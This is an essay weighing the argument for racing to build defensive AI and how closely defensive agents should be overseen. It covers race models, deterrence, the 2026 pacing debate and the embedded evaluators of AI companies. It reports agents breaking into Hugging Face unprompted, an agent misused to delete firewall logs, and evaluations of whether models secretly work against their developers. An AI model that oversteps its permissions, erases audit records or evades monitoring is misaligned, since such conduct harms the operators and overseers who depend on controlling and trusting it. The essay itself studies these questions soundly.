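# AI as a Defence Against AI: The Argument for Racing and the Oversight of Defensive Systems

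## The two questions and the terms they need

Defensive AI is AI that people use to prevent, detect or repair harm that others cause. Some of it is old and uncontroversial. Banks use it to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use it to catch phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), as Nouri (2025) notes in *To defend against malicious AI*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The newer kind uses frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies now use these models to find software flaws before attackers do. They also use the models to build agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code, with little human direction.

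Two disputes about such systems are easy to confuse. The first, about pace, is whether the need for defence justifies building AI faster. The second, about oversight, is whether people may watch a defensive system less closely than they would watch any other AI. Someone can favour speed and still want every defensive system watched closely, or oppose the race and worry little about a bank's fraud filter.

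### The racing argument in five premises

According to the racing argument, the need for defence justifies developing AI faster, because only advanced AI can defend people against other advanced AI. In a committee hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca, a Canadian legislator made this argument by asking whether Canada would be left without tools to defend itself if it and its treaty partners restrained development while Russia or China stayed out and carried on. Leopold Aschenbrenner goes much further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to hold a decisive military advantage, and he sees American leadership as the only realistic route to an international regime against its spread.

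*The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports a milder version of the argument from industry executives, who want AI to help build guardrails, stop rogue agents and secure systems. This is a claim about how to use AI. It becomes an argument for racing only if one adds that the AI needed for these tasks does not exist yet and must be built soon.

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

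1. Others will build dangerous AI whatever the would-be defender does.
2. Only AI of comparable capability can stop it.
3. The defender will have that AI in time.
4. Once the defender has it, it will protect people in practice.
5. Building faster adds less danger than the defence removes.

The conclusion needs all of them. Drop one and the reason for speed goes too, though it goes in a different way each time.

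If others would hold back when the would-be defender did, a treaty would provide the same safety at less risk. Supporters of racing have decent evidence that others would not. Nouri describes how China, without access to the best American chips, networked hundreds of weaker ones and narrowed the gap faster than many analysts had predicted. Open-weight models make restraint harder still. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run such a model without the developer's supervision and, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), modify it without restriction. This evidence does not establish how much of the rivals' pace is a response to the defender's own.

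If ordinary security or a more modest AI could stop the attack, nobody would need to speed up frontier AI development for the sake of defence. The evidence on this is mixed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed 337 incidents in its latest annual review. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports that most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses, and that no use of AI the centre observed created a new class of attack. That favours patching over racing. But the NCSC also judges that finding and patching every flaw by hand cannot keep pace with machines that discover them, and the racing argument is mostly about attackers who do not exist yet. Nouri's position fits neither camp neatly. He wants AI defences urgently, but he wants specialised ones because he does not think an off-the-shelf chatbot will defend a power grid.

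Timing also matters, because a country or company can lead in general capability and still get the particular defensive skill it needs too late. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats it as an open question whether automating AI research would bring offensive capabilities before the means to counter them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the possibility of "flash attacks", which compromise a system before human defenders can respond. A defence that arrives a month late would not stop such an attack. A supporter of racing can correctly answer that going slower would delay the defence further, but the extra speed helps very little if the defence comes too late at either pace.

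A defence that exists may also fail to protect the people who need it. Much of the dispute is about the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with the same technology. Theorists have worked out what happens to this balance when both sides invest more, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that such results matter only if companies do invest in defence. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) takes a related point from the scholar Rebecca Slayton, that the balance depends on the cost of building and managing a capable organisation, and that this cost falls unevenly. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, said in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that organisational politics is more often the obstacle to automated defence than technology is. Attackers can release an agent and see what happens,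 but defenders who do so may break the systems they are meant to protect. He therefore expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence might struggle to keep up. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain the most from whatever defence is available.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive capabilities. Attackers and defenders can both use a tool that finds software flaws. Faster progress could outpace safeguards, which are a provider's measures against misuse, such as trained refusals and filters that block requests. Mint's editorial *Futile to resist* observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each released models that can find and exploit security gaps, then offered subsidised protection to the operators those models had exposed. This sequence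 is a fair reason for suspicion, but it does not show whether the companies added more danger than they removed.

Developing AI quickly could add a danger even if the defence works perfectly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *could a company overpower nations* describes a company so far ahead that only its own AI could defend against its AI. If that company were Anthropic, everyone would rely on its model, Claude, for protection from Claude, and the police and armed forces would depend entirely on one firm.

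Someone who finds each premise plausible can easily overrate the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that the first premise has an 80% chance of being true, and that each later one has an 80% chance if those before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then about 33% (0.8^5). Some conditions that support one premise also weaken another. The closer the rivals are, the more likely they are to build dangerous AI anyway, but the less likely the defender is to be ready in time. Rushing to build AI for defence also becomes more dangerous the more capable that AI has to be.

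The premises of the argument for racing can be partly true, and a defence that reaches half the hospitals is still worth having. If the argument fails, building quickly may still be justified for other reasons, such as economic ones, but not as a defence.

### Three senses of "defensive"

People call an AI system defensive for its purpose, for its user or for its design.

A system can be defensive by purpose, like Google's Big Sleep agent, which helps security researchers find flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that it foiled an attempt to exploit one such flaw in 2025. A system can also be defensive by user, as when Anthropic gave companies such as Apple and Microsoft early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software first. Finally, a system can be defensive by design, like Nouri's example of a model inside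 a laboratory's DNA-synthesis pipeline that compares every requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and halts production when it detects toxin genes.

Changing who uses an AI system, or for what purpose, does not change what the system can do. An agent that hunts for software flaws has the same parameters and skill whether a defender or a criminal uses it, and only the use of its findings differs. The standard example is penetration testing, in which authorised experts attack a system to find its weak points. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), an AI that can automate such tests helps defenders to find and fix weaknesses and equally enables attackers to find and exploit them. A capability that serves both protection and attack is usually called dual use.

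Dual use also causes trouble for defenders, because a request to analyse an attack can look much the same whoever sends it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on American models hindered the platform's investigation, and it turned to a Chinese model instead, as Bomey and Sabin report.

A system's design partly indicates what it can do. A model that only compares DNA sequences cannot write malicious software, but it can still refuse a legitimate order from a vaccine laboratory or miss a dangerous sequence. Many defensive systems are also designed to block something or shut it down. Nouri, who favours such systems, wants them to face the same adversarial testing and supply-chain scrutiny as any national-security asset, because they will be embedded deep in critical infrastructure. A defence built on a general-purpose model and given tools does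 not offer the reassurance of a narrow design.

### Who can watch, and what they can see

External monitoring means that someone other than the AI system observes it and can intervene. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an agent partly by "relatively little human intervention during execution", and the definitions in the Singapore Consensus and the *International AI Safety Report* include systems with little or no human oversight. If a lack of supervision is part of what makes a system an agent, someone has to add external monitoring deliberately.

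The operator, the organisation that runs the system for its own purposes, has the best view of what the system does. *Who Owns This Agent* (2026) takes as typical an arrangement in which the model runs on the provider's computers, while the operator controls the agent's tools and the software that carries out its decisions. The operator can therefore see which commands the agent ran and which files it touched, and can withdraw its permissions or cut it off from the network. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts advises operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its internal processes, and to deny the agent write access to the logs. The operator's weakness as an overseer is that it wants the job done, and it may have too few staff to read what it records.

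The provider is the company that develops the model and gives others access to it. It logs requests and answers across all its customers, so it may notice a pattern that no single operator could. It can refuse a request or close an account. It cannot see into the operator's software, so it may know that its model wrote a command without knowing what the command did. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the provider can neither monitor how the model is used nor stop it.

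An outside body, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, mostly sees what the other two hand over. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires deployers (its word for operators) of systems it classes as high-risk to assign human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that deployers report these incidents to the provider first and the authorities afterwards. It proposes that they tell both at once, and that the authority be required to decide within a fixed period whether to restrict a system when a deployer brings credible evidence that it should stop. Such an authority can force a halt that neither company wants, but it will rarely do so while an incident is under way.

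The Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says this requirement rests on a naive assumption about agents, namely that a person can follow what an agent is doing in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

### How closely to watch a defender

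The best argument for lighter monitoring is speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts attacks that take minutes with earlier ones that took weeks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC expects attackers to automate entire intrusions soon. A defensive agent that has to wait for a person to approve each step may act too late to stop such an attack.

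Confidentiality is another reason for lighter oversight. Defensive systems take in sensitive operational data, and anyone who reads their logs learns where the network is weak. Each additional overseer gives attackers another place to steal that information. Many defensive systems also act only on their operator's own network, so the operator is the first to be harmed by a mistake. The NCSC's guidance on autonomous agents, which DIGIT describes, gives some support for lighter oversight. It starts from how much autonomy an agent needs, and distinguishes agents that only make suggestions from agents that take decisions on live systems. Giving both the same scrutiny would waste effort on those that only make suggestions.

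The argument for watching a defensive AI at least as closely as any other AI begins with its dual-use skills. An agent that can find a hole in a network has most of the skill needed to exploit it. Defensive work also requires privileged access, which attackers want. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an imaginary organisation that gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security patches on all devices. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply the latest patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow it to do both, and it deletes the record that might have exposed the insider.

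Trust makes this worse. Security specialists speak of a "confused deputy" when someone with few rights gets a trusted system to do what they could not do themselves. The trusted system acts under its own name, so the logs look legitimate and defenders detect the misuse late. People also tend to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias, and calling a system "defensive" probably won't make them more careful. A defensive system can also do damage without an attacker manipulating it. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, who welcomes AI defence at national scale, warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in hospitals or industrial plants the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack.

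Speed, the strongest reason for less oversight, is also a reason for more. The Australian centre and its partners warn that agents can outpace the people who monitor them, so that malicious behaviour goes unnoticed. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports the NCSC's conclusion that an organisation is not ready to deploy an agent if it cannot understand, monitor or contain what the agent does.

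Part of the disagreement comes from treating monitoring as one thing. A person can approve an action beforehand, watch it live and be ready to stop it, or check the records afterwards and reverse what went wrong. The need for speed is a serious objection to approving every action beforehand, but hardly an objection to keeping logs that the agent cannot alter. Confidentiality is a reason not to share data with outsiders, but it does not excuse the operator from monitoring the agent. How far confinement helps depends on who else relies on the network. A power company owns its control systems, but its customers lose electricity when a defensive agent shuts down the wrong substation.

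## Racing for protection: the argument between rival states and laboratories

Americans who call for a race against China to build advanced AI consider the system defensive only because of who would hold it. The case for building it depends heavily on two premises of the racing argument, that rivals will build dangerous AI anyway and that building quickly adds less danger than the defence removes.

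### The case for a lead

Supporters of racing worry most about coming second. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could hardly rely on its promise to use the system peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja do not conclude that anyone should race, but many people who share their fear do.

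Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry and let China or somebody else progress faster. The AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang said in the same month that the United States had to move fastest. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission later recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

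Mateusz, who collected these statements on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the American argument into four claims. The first is that AI can give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow world domination. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, and the third is that the country can get it soon enough to justify the expense. The fourth is that racing for it is the best option even if rivals respond by racing too. Supporters usually argue only for the fourth claim and assume the other three.

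Most critics say that China is not seeking this kind of AI and would start only if the United States did. As of early 2025, Mateusz found Chinese leaders mostly interested in specific applications of AI, which is far from seeking world domination. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had cited no evidence that Beijing was after a decisive advantage. If the critics are right, an American crash programme could start the race it is meant to win, but the evidence about China's intentions in early 2025 is now old.

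AI companies make a similar argument about their competitors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that well-directed AI systems will probably be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He also thinks that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's competitors copy its pace along with its safety practices. Amodei concedes that a company can also influence the others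 from second place, though less strongly.

### How competition reduces safety: a model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

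A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe, working AI as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ sets how much skill counts. When µ is large, the more capable team usually wins whatever its precautions, but when µ is small, a team can win by taking fewer precautions.

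Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and lower safety makes that win riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The team has no reason to cut safety further once the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

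With µ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

Less intuitively, the risk can rise as teams know more about capability. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33% if each knows only its own, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by skimping on safety. It is 42% if both teams know both capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so under full enmity a lead of 0.3 results in a safety level of 0.3.

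There are two exceptions. More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. With µ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When enmity and µ are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own.

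Supporters of racing can welcome the result that a leader who is far ahead has room to be careful. They can also object that the model contains no defence. The first AI settles everything, so a careful team cannot stop a careless one that has already won, and no team can stay out of the race. The model therefore explains why competition would make a racer's own system more dangerous, but it does not measure how much danger a defence would remove.

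### Comparing the risks of racing and waiting

Suppose a country estimates that if it waits, the risk of catastrophe from a rival's AI is 30%. If it races, the rival speeds up too, and the chance that the rival builds a dangerous system rises to 40%. Racing also gives the country a defence that stops half of such cases, which lowers the risk from the rival to 20%. But that figure leaves out the risk that the country's own system fails catastrophically.

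If that system has a 5% chance of failing, independently of what the rival does, the country's chance of escaping both dangers is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Its total risk is 24%, and racing is the better choice. If the chance of failure is 15%, the total risk is 32%, and waiting is better. The two options break even at a 12.5% chance of failure, since 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70.

These numbers are invented, and people disagree about what each one should be. The table gives the break-even point under other assumptions. A break-even point of 0% means that racing does no better than waiting, even if the country's own system is perfectly safe.

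| Assumption changed | Risk if the country waits | Risk from the rival if it races, after defence | Break-even failure rate of its own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Racing does not provoke the rival | 30% | 15% | 17.6% |
| The rival is more dangerous (50%, or 60% if provoked) | 50% | 30% | 28.6% |
| The defence stops a quarter of cases, not half | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| An agreement reduces the risk of waiting | 20% | 20% | 0% |

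People who believe China will race regardless use something like the second row. Mateusz's critics of racing would say the provocation is much larger than ten points. Someone who counts world domination by Beijing as a catastrophe will prefer the third row. The share of cases the defence stops depends on the offence-defence balance. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to raise that share by speeding up only protective technology.

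The failure rate of the country's own system is the hardest number to estimate, and racing probably increases it. If Armstrong and colleagues are right about the incentives, a country can't base its calculation for a race on the 5% failure rate its engineers would achieve at a comfortable pace.

### What if the prize is a Trojan horse?

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, accepts that companies and countries are racing but denies that this makes racing wise, even from a selfish point of view. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she imagines cities racing to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies get one, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. She argues that a city shouldn't want the biggest horse in its own square just because other cities are pulling hard.

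Her point matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others, and to justify giving up on coordination because they assume the other side will never stop. Both justifications depend on speed being in each side's interest. If the AI systems are a hidden danger to whoever builds them, a state or laboratory that understood this would stop racing whatever its rivals did, and it could try to explain the danger to them.

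Supporters of racing reply, reasonably, that the harm from a rival's AI may spread beyond the rival, so declining to build one's own does not make one safe. This is why they want a defence. But a second AI helps only if it is loyal. Amodei answers that its loyalty depends on the builder. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and he believes that careful developers can make the risk very small. TheZvi complains that he asserts this instead of arguing for it. The incidents of 2026 suggest that Anthropic doesn't yet build as carefully as Amodei, its chief executive, thinks necessary, since his own essay mentions failures there that were similar to OpenAI's, though less severe.

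In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what a country would do after winning the race to AGI. Suppose the United States gets there a year, or at most two, before China. China would then know that AGI is possible and have every reason to hurry. The United States could hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy a year of spectacular growth until China catches up. Gwern doubts that a government would carry out the drastic options, and he does not accept "ask the AGI" as a plan. He compares the racers to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who continued after it became clear that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects, and so gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own bomb.

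Amodei gave one of the more specific answers in an earlier essay. *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead and then share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy. He has also suggested that a temporary lead might become permanent, because the leader's AI can help build better AI. Mateusz doubts that even a large advantage would be enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted, and it has no comparable superiority over China. A lead that is not decisive could leave both countries in an armed standoff with more dangerous weapons.

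Gwern's question is less damaging to the case for racing if the only aim is defence. A country could use a year's lead to repair its software, and many of those repairs would still work after the rival caught up. But the American arguments for a lead are mostly about being stronger than the rival, and that protection would end once the rival caught up.

### Deterrence instead of a lead

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wang proposed a different form of protection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Two years earlier, Wang had wanted the country to move fastest. The three now argued that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

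The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a dangerous project before it succeeds, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do this today. Frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

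They want states to tie sabotage to particular activities, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. States would announce escalating responses, keep talking about where the limits lie, and avoid fortifying their own projects in ways that look like a bid for dominance. Later they would let each other verify their activities, for example by inspecting data centres.

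If MAIM describes the world correctly, the racing argument's third premise, that the defender will have the AI in time, is doubtful. The closer a country gets to a decisive lead, the more reason its rivals have to wreck its project.

Hendrycks and Khoja also restate and answer their critics' objections. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get a decisive advantage, because the two countries' capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. David Abecassis fears that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections. Nobody has observed a recursion yet, so the safety of the arrangement depends on those projections.

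Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues object that a determined racer would not be deterred, because giving up the project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. They also fear that states would attack too early on the basis of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a determined racer would have to use resources to protect its project, and that the race for superintelligence creates the danger of a mistaken attack, with or without MAIM. Their point about the race is fair, but MAIM also discourages states from hardening their projects, and a project that is easy for a rival state to sabotage is also easier for criminals to break into.

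Deterrence also requires states to monitor each other's AI development, and until they agree on inspections, they rely on their intelligence services to do this. Spies may learn that a large training run is under way, but they are less likely to find out whether the resulting system does what its developers intend.

### The dispute over slowing down in 2026

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. Their reason was the one in the race model, that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

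The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, but they disagreed about a lot. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

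Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had done so without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from models too weak to show it. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk.

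His plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares these "embedded evaluators" to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

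The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still insisted on keeping the lead over China, through restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models. In terms of the sum above, he thinks the leader can use some of its lead to make its own system safer without making the rival more dangerous. This is plausible only while the lead is comfortable. TheZvi thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei does.

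Altman said that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the call but expected research to continue at the same speed while companies held back releases. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

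President Trump rejected the idea. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's conditions gave the newspaper some grounds for this. A slowdown that keeps one side ahead gives the other little reason to join, and in the race model it does not reduce enmity.

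### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. Each also agrees to hire an independent auditor or evaluator and put a board committee in charge of the results.

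None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models, so a company can accept audits and still race. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Zuckerberg had seen no need for a slowdown, so it is easy to understand why he called the accord a significant positive step.

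The accord also lets the companies choose their auditors. It names no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the signatories promised to meet regularly and develop standards. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

Good auditors would also face a technical problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research, who finds it very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex, particularly when several agents interact. An embedded evaluator can at least look at what happened during training and internal use, whereas an outsider with a finished model has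 to guess what to test.

### What the companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding.

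OpenAI had a rougher start. In October it dismissed three employees, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose tasks TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

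- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
- Transluce spends six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
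- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The evaluators get access to material that outsiders rarely see, such as unreleased models, training data and internal monitoring records. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The evaluators still have much less access than employees, since they cannot read the company's Slack messages and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. All three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. TheZvi thinks the agreements are still worth having, and that Anthropic has not delivered full employee-like access either, partly because both companies want to protect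 their intellectual property.

Anthropic slowed down a little. It postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on the next one, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety. Six weeks is about an eighth of the shortest delay that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports.

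The second step had produced proposals but no binding limit on pace. In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require embedded evaluators and let the government block unsafe models. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. TheZvi would like him to say whether he would support a pause that bound every relevant party, including China, because if he would not, China is not his main reason. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

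The White House made a small start on the third step by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help each government avoid mistaking an accident in the other country for an attack, but it would not oblige either to slow down.

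## Buterin's proposal to speed up defence only

Amodei and his critics argue about how fast AI should develop, but Vitalik Buterin thinks the direction of progress matters too. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, where the *d* also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, and to be unusually careful with superintelligent AI.

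Most of the technologies Buterin favours are defensive by design. An air filter, for example, can't be used to attack anyone, whoever owns it. If enough of these tools work, they weaken the racing argument's second premise, because something other than comparable AI can prevent much of the harm. The proposal also tests the fourth premise, because a filter protects people only after someone installs it.

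### What Buterin would speed up

Buterin sorts defence into four kinds. Large-scale physical defence mostly means resilient infrastructure, such as satellite internet and ways to live without long supply chains. Biological defence includes air filters, ultraviolet lamps, wastewater monitoring, cheap tests, and vaccines that local facilities can make. Cyber defence includes hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as citizenship, without revealing anything else. "Info defence" helps people spot scams and falsehoods. His favourite example is Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

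Buterin wants all this decentralised because he distrusts plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. Those people may themselves be the source of the danger. He also thinks free societies last longer where defence is easy, and that Switzerland's mountains partly explain its devolved government. Where attack is easy, someone can gain power by offering protection and then keep it permanently. In all nine polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to advanced AI over a monopoly by any company, government or international body, though his followers are not a representative sample.

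### Slower AI, faster protection

In 2023 Buterin said little about how to slow AI down. He returned to the question in *d/acc* (2025) in response to the criticism he found most compelling. People in AI safety had told him that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build all these defences.

Buterin proposed legal liability for harm that AI causes and, if liability was not enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stopped it from running unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would authorise every device or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army.

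Buterin's proposal is very different from racing. He criticises Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to gain a decisive lead and then impose limits on China, and would rather limit everyone equally. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he writes that superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in thirty. He thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, so he wants AI capabilities to spread. But he does not think publishing a frontier model is enough to justify faster progress.

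In the earlier invented example comparing racing and waiting, racing lowered a country's risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20% at best. A defence available without racing would lower the risk by as much if it prevented a third of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and the country would not have to build a dangerous system of its own.

### Differential technological development

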